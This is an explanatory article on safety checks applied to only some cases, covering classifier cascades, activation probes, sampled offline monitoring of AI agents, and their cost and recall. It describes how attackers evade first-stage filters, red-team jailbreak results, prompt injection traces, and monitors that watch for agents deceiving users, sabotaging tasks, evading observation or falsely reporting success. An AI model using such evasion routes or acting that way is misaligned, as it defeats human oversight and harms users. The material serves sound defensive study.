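# Safety checks applied to only some cases to save cost, and how the gaps are found

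## What selective checking is and why defenders accept it

A selective check is a safety check that runs on only some of the cases it could apply to. Tax authorities audit some returns, and customs officers open some containers. Much of computer security and AI safety works the same way, because checking everything would take more compute, time or money than the defender is willing to spend. The remaining protection depends on how good the check is and which cases it never runs on.

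Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built a classifier (a model trained to sort text into harmful and harmless) that looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifier could check every exchange between Claude and its users, but an earlier check can reduce how many it has to process. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long trial of this approach on live traffic, starting in December 2025. The earlier check was a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations and needs almost no extra computation. It screened every exchange and passed about 5.5% to the main classifier, while the other 94.5% received no check beyond the probe.

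Coverage is the share of cases on which a check runs, so the more expensive classifier's coverage in that trial was 5.5%. An exempt case is one on which the check does not run, and the selection rule decides which cases are exempt. In that trial, the rule compared the probe's score with a threshold. Among the cases the check runs on, recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags.

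Cases can be exempted by rule, by chance or by mistake. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a software flag meant for internal use switched off Anthropic's weapons classifiers on its human feedback platforms. The gap was unintended and lasted from May 2025 to April 2026.

### The share of attacks caught

A recall figure describes only the cases that the check read. To learn what a selective check does for the defender, one more number has to go in:

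share of attacks caught = share of attacks checked × recall on the attacks checked

If a selection rule sends 400 of 1,000 attacks to a check with 95% recall, the check flags 380, so the defence catches 38% of attacks. Of the 620 that get through, 20 were checked but not flagged, and 600 were never checked. A perfect check would raise the share caught only to 40%, whereas sending 600 attacks to the existing check would raise it to 57%.

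The identity is the definition of conditional probability, so it holds for any selection rule. The second factor must be recall on the attacks that the rule sends to the check, which may be easier or harder to spot than those in a general test set. If a filter sends only blatant attacks to the check, the check will look better than it is.

Published figures for an AI agent show the multiplication. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each step it reads everything so far and writes either text or a tool call, which is a request for an outside action such as running a command or sending an email. The result of a tool call is added to the text that the model reads at the next step.

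Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. A fast yes-or-no filter judges each action that reaches the classifier, and a slower stage that reasons in writing checks only the actions the filter flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the filter missed 6.6% and the two stages together missed 17%. The second stage therefore received 93.4% of the actions and blocked 83%, which is about 89% of those it received (83 ÷ 93.4). The same calculation for 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out shows that 98.2% reached the second stage and that it blocked about 96% of those. The results for real actions are rough because the sample is small.

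### Coverage of traffic and coverage of attacks

The 5.5% in Anthropic's trial is the share of traffic checked, but the identity uses the share of attacks checked. How far the two differ depends on the rule for selecting cases, and four kinds of rule are common.

- In a cascade, a cheap check reads everything and passes suspicious cases to a dearer one. Viola and Jones used the idea in 2001 to speed up object detection in images, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts.
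- Random sampling gives each case the same chance of a check.
- A fixed exemption takes a whole class of cases out, as when Claude Code lets its agent read files without consulting the classifier.
- A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, can apply a heuristic and protect only the functions that look risky, which is how many programs get their stack canaries (secret values in a function's memory that reveal a buffer overflow).

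Random sampling checks, on average, the same share of attacks as of traffic, so a 5% sample of traffic includes about 5% of the attacks. The other rules aim to check a larger share of attacks than of traffic. In an earlier version of Anthropic's cascade, the first stage sent only about 10% of traffic to the next stage, but Cunningham and colleagues had set its threshold to flag the vast majority of the attacks their own testers had written.

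The rule for choosing which cases to check can greatly affect how many failures are caught. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies agents that report success on tasks they have failed, and compares two selectors that could each send 10% of agent runs to human review. A lightweight statistical detector selected 72% of the false successes, while the best selector built on a large language model selected 13%, barely more than random selection would. If reviewers recognised 95% of the false successes sent to them, they would catch 68% of all false successes with the statistical detector and 12% with the language model, in the same number of hours.

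Those agents were not trying to evade the selector. An adaptive attacker, who learns which cases are checked and moves to those that are not, drives the share of attacks checked back down while the share of traffic checked stays the same. Suppose a rule sends 5% of traffic and 90% of attacks to a check with 95% recall, so the defence catches 85.5% of attacks. If attackers rework their methods until the rule sends only 20% of attacks to the check, the defence catches 19%. The defender's dashboard could look the same before and after, with 5% of traffic escalated and the check as accurate as before on the cases it receives.

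Disguising a request can make the model's answer worse, which limits how much an attacker gains by evading a check. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two attacks that hide a request from a classifier. The model's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one and to 49% under the other, so an attacker who gets through may get a worse answer. They found this only slightly reassuring, since the gap between the two attacks suggests that other disguises exist that reduce accuracy less. Random sampling is more robust in one respect, because an attacker who cannot predict which cases will be checked cannot push coverage below the sampling rate, though a 5% rate guarantees little coverage.

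### What selection saves

Selective checking most obviously saves compute. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's first weapons classifiers, which ran on all traffic, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, while the version that runs a probe first adds roughly 1%. Part of that drop came from better engineering of the classifiers.

Closely reading agents' records costs far more per case, too much for anyone to do it for every run. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes how two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, went through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries after a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. The work took six days on site instead of the planned two, and the AI-assisted analysis used about $400,000 of API credits.

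Delay matters when an action has to wait for the verdict. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden backdoors in agents, timed a fast classifier at 4 milliseconds per tool call. Having a language model judge the calls that the classifier marked critical raised this to about half a second with a small open model and two seconds with a commercial one. Over a run of 200 tool calls, the delay with a judge adds up to roughly two to seven minutes.

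Human attention is scarcer than any of these. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles Anthropic's published figures on the monitoring of its own internal agents. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. People read about 50, which is one in 2,000 of those flagged and at most about one in a million of all transcripts. Automated filters choose the 50, so human review is also a selective check, with very low coverage.

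Asking people to check everything does not solve this, because they catch a smaller share of attacks as they check more cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. The company also paid 1,053 testers to work through coding sessions and swapped one prompt in each session for a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automated classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts. They worked in a test environment with none of their own code at stake, so people guarding their own projects may take more care. Still, at these rates, a check that catches 89% of the attacks it sees but sees only 40% of them would stop about 36% of all attacks, compared with 13.6% for people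 checking every case.

### Why false alarms alone can force selection

Imagine that compute were free and the check instant. A defender might still be unable to run it on everything.

Suppose one case in 100,000 is harmful and the check has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which sounds strict. Among 10 million cases, 100 are harmful and 9,999,900 are not. The check wrongly flags one in a thousand of the harmless ones, about 10,000 cases. Even with perfect recall, that makes about 100 false alarms for each true one. At five minutes a flag, sorting them would take some 840 hours. In general:

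false alarms per true alarm = (false-positive rate × harmless share) ÷ (recall × harmful share)

The harmful share is in the denominator, so the ratio gets worse as harm gets rarer. People tend to look at the low false-positive rate and forget how rare the harm is. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson described this error in intrusion detection as the base-rate fallacy. He illustrated it with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% false-positive rate, which again flags about 100 healthy people for each sick one. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) concludes that in computer networks a 1% rate produces thousands of false alarms a day and makes many detection systems unusable.

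A selection rule helps by raising the share of harmful cases among those checked. If a rule sends 5% of the 10 million cases to the check, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones, the check processes 500,000 cases and raises about 500 false alarms, between five and six for each true one. The other ten harmful cases go unchecked. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because it assumes the same false-positive rate as before, whereas the check will often wrongly flag the same harmless cases as the rule.

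A defender could instead make the check itself stricter, so that it raises fewer false positives. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of malicious commands whose own detector produced far more false positives than expected, argues against this because it risks missing real attacks. The study favors having human analysts review more flags. That is sound advice where there are enough analysts, but if they can read only 50 of 100,000 flags a week, most of the sifting has to be automated.

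The limit on false alarms also affects how to read published recall figures. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) note in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that a deployer can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of harmless traffic, and they report recall at a false-positive rate of up to 10%. That rate is suitable for comparing monitors on a test set where harm is common, but with one harmful case in 100,000, it would mean at least 10,000 false alarms for each harmful case caught. By comparison, Anthropic's weapons classifiers refused 0.05% of queries in the trial on live traffic.

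### Blocking an action and finding it afterwards

The consequences of a false alarm or a missed attack depend on when the check runs. A blocking check holds the action until the check finishes. It can prevent the harm, but every user waits for it and every false alarm interrupts someone. The interruption can be mild. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way, so a false alarm leads to one retry.

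Offline monitoring reviews an agent's recorded actions after they happen. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement at AI companies, in which a monitoring model flags suspicious transcripts for human reviewers to judge. Because no one is waiting for the result, the monitor can be slower and cover more. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has extended its offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

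The weakness is that some harm cannot be undone. Pramod and colleagues give the example of stolen data. Discovery can also take months. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a two-stage search for models that had reached the open internet. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for closer review. In August, the company found an incident that had happened in January.

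A blocking check needs good timing as well as good recall. Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 agent transcripts. In the harmful ones, they marked the stretch from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the harmful goal. On attacks that split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, one of their best monitors flagged 93% of the harmful transcripts, but at most half of its first flags fell inside that stretch. Nearly all the rest came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm. An early flag matters little in offline review, but a blocking check would have stopped the agent before it had done anything wrong.

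## Cheap classifiers that decide what the expensive classifier reads

To stop a harmful answer before the user sees it, a company has to check traffic while the model is still writing. Running a capable classifier on all that traffic is expensive, so companies usually use a cascade, in which a cheap classifier decides what the expensive one reads. Anthropic and OpenAI run cascades on their public models, Google has tested one for Gemini, and Claude Code's two-stage action classifier works the same way.

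In a two-stage cascade, the cheap classifier scores every exchange (a user's message and the model's reply) for how harmful it looks. Exchanges that score above a threshold set by the operator go to the expensive classifier, which decides whether the user gets the answer. The rest go through with no further check. Lowering the threshold raises the escalation rate, the share of all exchanges that reach the second stage.

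### The arithmetic of a cascade

Every exchange incurs the cost of the first stage, and only the escalated ones incur the cost of the second:

cost per exchange = c1 + f × c2

A cascade costs c1 + f·c2 per input on average, where c1 is the cost of the cheap classifier, c2 is the cost of the expensive one, and f is the fraction of inputs escalated. Running the expensive classifier on everything costs c2 per input, so the cascade's relative cost is c1/c2 + f, and it saves money only if that sum is below 1. For example, if the cheap classifier costs half as much as the expensive one and escalates half the inputs, the sum is 1 and the cascade saves nothing.

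For a cascade, the formula for the share of attacks caught becomes:

recall of the cascade = r1 × r2

Here r1 is the share of harmful exchanges that the first stage escalates, and r2 is the second stage's recall on those.

The two stages' false alarm rates multiply in the same way, since the user loses a harmless answer only if both stages flag it. A cascade therefore refuses fewer harmless requests and misses more harmful ones than the second stage would if it ran alone on everything at the same threshold.

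### What Anthropic's cascades cost

Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades to catch requests for help with weapons. In the earlier one, both stages were language models that Anthropic had fine-tuned as classifiers. The first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic, so the cascade cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second stage on all traffic.

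The first stage accounts for 77% of the 0.43 total. Halving the escalation rate would have lowered the total only to 0.38, so any large saving had to come from a cheaper first stage.

The later cascade, used in the month-long live trial, replaced the first language model with a probe. The probe uses almost no compute and the escalation rate is 5.5%, so the formula gives a total of about 0.055. Dividing 0.43 by 0.055 gives about 7.8, which matches the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report between the two cascades.

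The formula fits the step before that one less well. The earlier cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier it replaced, but a newer, better-engineered second-stage model accounted for a threefold saving by itself, more than selection contributed. That leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade, where the formula predicts 2.3. Rounding in the published figures may explain part of the gap.

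Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much computation a probe needs on Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on every layer of the version with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Serving a model involves more than arithmetic, though. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured a probe's effect on working server software at the AI company Reflection AI. The server released each piece of text only after the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing one of the model's four graphics processors, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own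 fifth processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%.

Their probe is more elaborate than Anthropic's, so these figures do not apply directly to Anthropic's system. But that whole system adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model, so even half a percent for the first stage would matter.

### What the red-teamers found

To find out whether their cascade saved money by missing attacks, Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers, known as red-teamers, up to $35,000 to break each system. Testers had to find one method that worked across eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

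The four systems were a pair of classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs; a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the question; and the two cascades.

| System | Relative compute | Refusal rate on live traffic | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
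| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

In the last column, the first cascade has the same rate as the single classifier and uses less than a fifth of the compute, but the two rates are based on only five finds and two finds. If each find is an independent rare event, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the rates runs from about one sixth to about ten. The data are therefore compatible with the cascade being several times easier or several times harder to break than the classifier it replaced.

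The same caution applies to the best figure in the table. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. The chance of finding one or none would have been about 12%, so the improvement is likely but far from certain. That calculation also assumes the finds are independent, which they probably are not, because a tester with one working idea tries variations on it.

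Conditions also changed between rounds. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the marking scheme, and raised the rewards for attacks that worked on everything. These changes should have helped the testers, which would make the cascades' results more impressive. The systems also guarded different Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues think this difference barely affects the comparison between the first two systems, because earlier work found that robustness depends mostly on the classifier.

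The first cascade may have been easier to attack than the single exchange classifier, judging by the time attacks took. One attack on the single exchange classifier got answers to all eight questions and took 100 hours to find. The high-risk attacks on the first cascade took 33 hours on average, although none got answers to all eight at that level of detail. With substantial effort, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on most questions in a field) for the first cascade. Cunningham and colleagues do not report whether the version with a probe stops these jailbreaks.

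That version also refused more live traffic than the previous cascade (0.050% against 0.036%), so some of its apparent robustness could come from blocking more of everything instead of classifying more accurately.

### How a probe learns to spot harm

While a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for how harmful the text looks at that token. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the only extra work is the multiplication and addition.

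The labels used to train such a probe mark whether a whole exchange is harmful, but the probe has to give a score at every token, before the rest of the answer exists. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, then one turns to weapons and the other stays harmless. Under ordinary training, the probe would learn to score the shared paragraph at 50%, since half of the exchanges that start that way are labeled harmful. That score is useless because the paragraph itself is harmless.

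Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. First, they smoothed the score by averaging it over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot set off an alarm. In use, they replace the 16-token window with a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because it needs only one stored number.

The second change is a weighted loss. Training reduces a penalty for wrong scores, and this loss weights each token's penalty by exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over the exchange. If two tokens score −3 and +3, the second gets 99.75% of their combined weight. In a harmful exchange, the penalty therefore falls mostly on the passage the probe already scores as harmful, and hardly at all on a harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, it falls mostly on the highest-scoring passage, so training lowers that passage's scores. This suits a check on live text, where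 a single false alarm can interrupt the whole answer.

The probe did best with both changes and worst with neither. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training, it missed about 1.4% of attacks when it could use every layer of the model, and more when it could use fewer. At the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, it beat the smaller of the two language-model classifiers and nearly matched the larger one, but it flagged harmless science questions more often.

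*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found a similar but smaller result. Linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

### Why the probe's score also counts in the final decision

Anthropic's two language-model classifiers tend to rank attacks alike. Both read the text of the exchange and were fine-tuned on the same kind of data. The probe was trained on similar data but uses the activations of the model writing the answer. On the red-team exchanges, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's rankings correlated less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's rankings did. They infer that the probe detects signals the classifiers miss.

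In a strict cascade of a probe and a classifier, differing misses reduce recall because an attack gets through if either stage misses it. Suppose each stage would catch 90% of attacks if it saw them all. The cascade catches 90% if both stages miss the same 10%, but only 81% if their misses are independent.

Anthropic's design avoids this in part by keeping the probe's score after escalation. For an escalated exchange, the final score is

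final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

so a classifier that sees little wrong can still be outweighed by a probe that sees a lot. On the recorded attacks, averaging the probe with the larger classifier let through fewer than averaging the two language models did, even though the second language model costs far more to run than the probe. The researchers chose the mixing weights on the same data they used for the test, which flatters the result somewhat. Equal weights did almost as well, so the effect is probably small.

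The system averages the probe's and classifier's scores only for cases the probe escalates. If the probe gives an attack a low score, the classifier never reads it and can't outweigh that score.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can shape a model's output more easily than its internal activations. Google's results support this only in part. In tests of misuse for cyberattacks, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that the selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used publicly known jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model used as a classifier, missed 8.7%. When another model rewrote the attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

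### OpenAI's biology monitor sorts by topic first

A first stage can sort content by topic without judging whether it is harmful. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a monitor in which a fast classifier decides only whether content concerns biology. If it does, a second model reasons about the content and places it in a taxonomy of biological threats, and that classification determines whether the user may see it. The monitor covers all of the agent's traffic, scanning user messages, calls to outside tools and final outputs.

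The first classifier can judge a request's topic more easily than its intent. A dangerous request that poses as coursework is still about biology, so a topic check sends it to the second classifier anyway. The same check also sends every biology student's homework there. This extra load is manageable when the topic is a small part of all traffic, but much less so when it is a large part.

OpenAI published recall for each tier. It set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content in data resembling live traffic, and measured 96.0%. About 74% of what the classifier flagged was about biology. In a separate test, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and about 65% of what it flagged was dangerous. OpenAI deliberately made this test hard by including borderline cases, as well as jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed.

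Multiplying the two figures gives 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, but this is a poor estimate of what the system catches. The monitor should do better on ordinary dangerous requests, which are easier than the second test, so the estimate may be too low. But the 96% is recall on biology content in general. Recall could be much lower on biology questions disguised as something else to evade that step, which would make the estimate too high.

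Attacks by outside teams give some idea of how well the two tiers work in combination. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI patched all seven. The company then reused the same two tiers for GPT-5 without retesting them.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, testers in a campaign on the Gray Swan platform reported 277 jailbreaks in 28,367 attempts. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and concluded that its monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors. But if OpenAI ran only the second tier on those examples, the review did not test the topic classifier. The research organisation FAR.AI spent 80 hours on the system and found a possible way past the whole monitor, though with much worse answers. OpenAI wrote that it was addressing some of FAR.AI's findings and would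 strengthen the system after release.

### Probe cascades at other companies

Google's cascade uses two thresholds. If the probe's score is below the lower one, the request passes. Above the upper one, the probe alone marks the request as harmful, and a language model decides only the uncertain cases in between. Recall is then no longer a simple product:

recall = share of attacks above the upper threshold + share between the thresholds × recall of the language model on those

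*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports the lowest error when about 8% of requests went to the language model. That error was lower than either classifier's alone, although the error bars are wide and overlap. Another setting had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. With a probe that costs almost nothing, the cost formula implies that only about 2% of the work reached the language model in that setting.

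False alarms do more harm when the probe can refuse on its own. When Google's researchers tuned their thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. Anthropic's probe can only escalate, so far more false alarms are acceptable.

In Google's tests, a linear probe that averages its score over the whole input missed 99% of attacks in very long inputs, because a short harmful passage barely moves the average. The researchers cut the miss rate on the same attacks to 3% with a probe that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, weighting some tokens more than others. Google has since put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

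*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out other differences between the two designs. Anthropic's probe uses every layer of the model and judges the question together with the answer, while Google's uses a single middle layer and judges only the input. Google's subject is also harder because requests for help with a cyberattack look much like requests for help with defence or ordinary coding, while few people have an everyday reason to ask about nerve agents.

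*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a fast classifier that OpenAI uses to scan every conversation with its GPT-5.6 models for material about biological, chemical or cyber attacks. For two of the models, Sol and Terra, OpenAI has supplemented this topic filter with a second classifier that monitors the model's activations. The second classifier can pause an answer midway and send it to a reasoning model, which releases or withholds it.

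Two first-stage classifiers that look at different things can each catch attacks the other misses. If either can trigger the reasoning model, an attack has to get past both to avoid it. Two classifiers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their misses were independent. The less correlated their misses are, the higher their combined recall.

More users also notice such a system. OpenAI reports that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models. It acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

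OpenAI monitors its own internal traffic with a longer chain. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. According to SecurityWeek, the activation classifiers inspect every token the model produces and the system escalates anomalies. The two formulas extend to any number of stages. Each new stage adds its cost times the share of traffic that reaches it, and multiplies recall by the share of real incidents it passes on. If four automated stages each passed on 95% of the real incidents they received, about 81% would reach a person.

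Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra compute, far more than Anthropic's 1%. The two figures cover different work. Anthropic's classifiers look for one narrow class of dangerous question, whereas OpenAI introduced its monitoring after its agents were involved in a hacking incident. A cascade uses the least compute when the harm is narrow enough for the first classifier to rule out nearly every case.

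### Whether the second stage is still needed

Alfano and colleagues found a setting where the expensive classifier is not clearly more accurate than the cheap one, although cascades are usually justified by assuming that it is. They trained a probe on about a million labelled passages, mostly from long sessions in which an agent worked on computer security tasks. They compared it with Kimi K3, a large open-weight language model that judged each passage in a single call.

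The probe flagged 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 flagged 72.7% when both were set to flag at most about 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. The gap is smaller than it looks because the probe also flagged more harmless passages, 10.8% against 7.2%. The probe also had an advantage over a general-purpose model because it was trained on labels produced by the same procedure as the test labels. The two were nearly level, at 94.1% and 92.6%, on the simpler question of whether a session contained any harm.

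For single requests outside a long session, the language model, Kimi K3, raised fewer false alarms than the probe. At the strictest setting, the probe caught 67.6% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and wrongly flagged 0.13%. That pattern suits a cascade, where the first stage needs to catch many harmful requests and may raise many false alarms, and the second has to clear the harmless requests without letting too many harmful ones through.

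Unlike a text classifier, a probe works only for the model whose activations it was trained on, and only for someone who has access to those activations. A business that rents a model from another company can place a text classifier in front of it but usually cannot attach a probe.

The guarded model can also serve as the cheap classifier. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude receives a short instruction after each response and writes a brief assessment of the conversation. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment adds only a few tokens.

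On Claude Fable 5, this classifier flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If the stronger classifier read only the conversations this one flagged, it would miss 22% of those it would otherwise have flagged. Anthropic uses this classifier in addition to its other checks, so its misses don't reduce what those checks catch. It has also found large-scale misuse that the company's other methods had not identified.

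### What the first stage lets through

The second stage never checks what the first stage passes as harmless, so the recall of the whole cascade cannot exceed r1, the recall of the first stage. The attacks that the first stage misses do not appear in the second stage's records, so estimating their number requires checking some of the traffic that the first stage passed.

An attacker who knows this has reason to target the first stage, which is usually the weaker model. Most published figures for probes come from recorded attacks that were not designed to evade the probe. Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks by an automated red-teaming agent and found that their probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. They point out that the agent had received no feedback from the probe, so the result measures how many existing attacks the probe intercepts. Even without that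 feedback, at least one attack got through for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested.

Defenders of cascades reply that the first threshold can be set low, because escalating a harmless exchange is much less serious than refusing it. In Anthropic's system, the probe escalated 5.5% of traffic and the full system refused 0.05%, so about 110 exchanges went to the second stage for each refusal. If the probe had refused everything above its threshold, users would have lost about 110 times as many answers. Because the second stage cleared most of these exchanges, they took only a little more compute and delayed the user briefly, if at all.

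The threshold for escalation could be set lower. When the probe uses almost no compute, the compute added by the cascade rises in proportion to the escalation rate. Raising the rate from 5.5% to 22% would increase the added compute from about 1% to about 4% of what the model itself uses. The first Anthropic classifiers added 23.7%, so a company that was willing to accept that much could now use a much more cautious threshold. False refusals would rise too, though probably by less than fourfold, because the newly escalated exchanges would be less suspicious than those already escalated.

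How much recall this adds depends on where the missed attacks score. A slightly lower threshold would send an attack that scores just below the current one to the second stage. An attack disguised to look like average traffic would get there only if the probe escalated about half of all traffic, which by the same arithmetic would add about 9% to the cost of running the model.

Anthropic's averaging of the two scores also makes attacks with low probe scores harder to block. Suppose the system refuses whenever the combined score is above zero. If the probe gives an attack a score of −2, the system refuses only if the classifier's score is above 2.4, which corresponds to a probability of harm of about 92%. An operator who lowers the first threshold to catch disguised attacks would therefore also have to reduce the probe's weight in the final score, or many of those attacks would reach the second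 stage and still get through.

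## Monitoring a sample of AI agent traffic

A cascade runs at least a cheap check on every exchange. AI companies have been less thorough with their internal agents, which write code, run experiments and take tests. They mostly review these agents' work afterwards, and they review only a random sample of some traffic. In August 2026, Anthropic's sampling rates ranged from every case to one in 5,000.

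### From a recorded run to a human reader

Offline monitoring uses a trace, the full record of one agent run. The monitoring model scores how suspicious the trace looks. A second stage can then discard common kinds of false alarm before people read some of the remaining traces.

Anthropic described its own version in its risk report of August 14, 2026. In the same report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". The commentator thezvi quotes the monitoring section at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The monitors look for serious violations of what the user wanted, deception of the user, sabotage of the task, damage to Anthropic's security, and attempts by an agent to make itself or other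 agents harder to observe. The second stage summarizes the flagged material and picks out the most worrying actions for the researchers, who do about 50 reviews a week.

According to thezvi, the second stage cut false alarms about 185-fold in Anthropic's tests, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms.

thezvi would also widen the search. Every item on Anthropic's list is a known kind of misconduct, and a monitor that looks only for those may pass over something new. The suggested remedy is to have the monitor flag anything it cannot explain, at least some of the time. That would send more harmless oddities to the 50 places in the weekly reading, so it would need more readers or a better filter.

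### Why reading an agent's history is expensive

The misuse-monitoring benchmark that Pramod and colleagues published in October 2026 gives a way to calculate the cost of monitoring. They define a monitor by its view (which part of the trace it reads), its cadence (at which messages it runs) and its scoring method. The reading cost is the total length of the view across all the monitor's runs.

Suppose a trace has N messages of equal length. A monitor that reads each new message once reads N messages in total. A monitor that rereads the whole history every time reads one message at the first check, two at the second and so on:

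messages read = 1 + 2 + … + N = N(N + 1) ÷ 2

The total amount the monitor reads grows with the square of the trace's length, so a trace twice as long costs about four times as much to monitor. For a trace of N messages, the rereading monitor reads (N + 1) ÷ 2 times as much as a monitor that reads everything once. That factor is 36.5 for a 72-message trace that Pramod and colleagues use as an example, and about 1,000 for an agent run of 2,000 steps.

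The gap is usually smaller in practice, because many monitors skip some messages and messages vary in length. Other choices raise the cost. The researchers averaged five scores at each check for the monitors they ran on their own machines, and a monitor that reasons step by step before scoring writes ten to a hundred times as much text.

### What the history adds

If a monitor could do as well by reading only the latest message, most of this cost would disappear. The benchmark tests this on its roughly 6,200 traces with 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 are prompts given to general-purpose models and three use specialised safety classifiers.

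The traces cover two kinds of attack. In the first, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. There are 1,165 traces of this type, about half of them harmless controls, and another 582 in which harmless requests separate the harmful ones. The second is prompt injection, in which a tool returns text, such as an email, that contains a malicious instruction. The agent obeys the instruction in about two thirds of the 2,828 prompt injection traces and ignores it in the rest. The remaining 1,644 traces end with the agent refusing a harmful request.

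The table gives results for four monitors built on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. Each monitor could flag at most 10% of harmless traces. "In time" means the monitor's first flag came between the first harmful commitment and the completion of the harm.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split requests: flagged | Split requests: flagged in time | Injections: flagged | Injections: flagged in time |
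|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message only; judges the agent's action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole history; judges what the requests add up to | 96% | 17% | no usable threshold | no usable threshold |
| Whole history; judges the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotations picked from the history by one model call and scored by another | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

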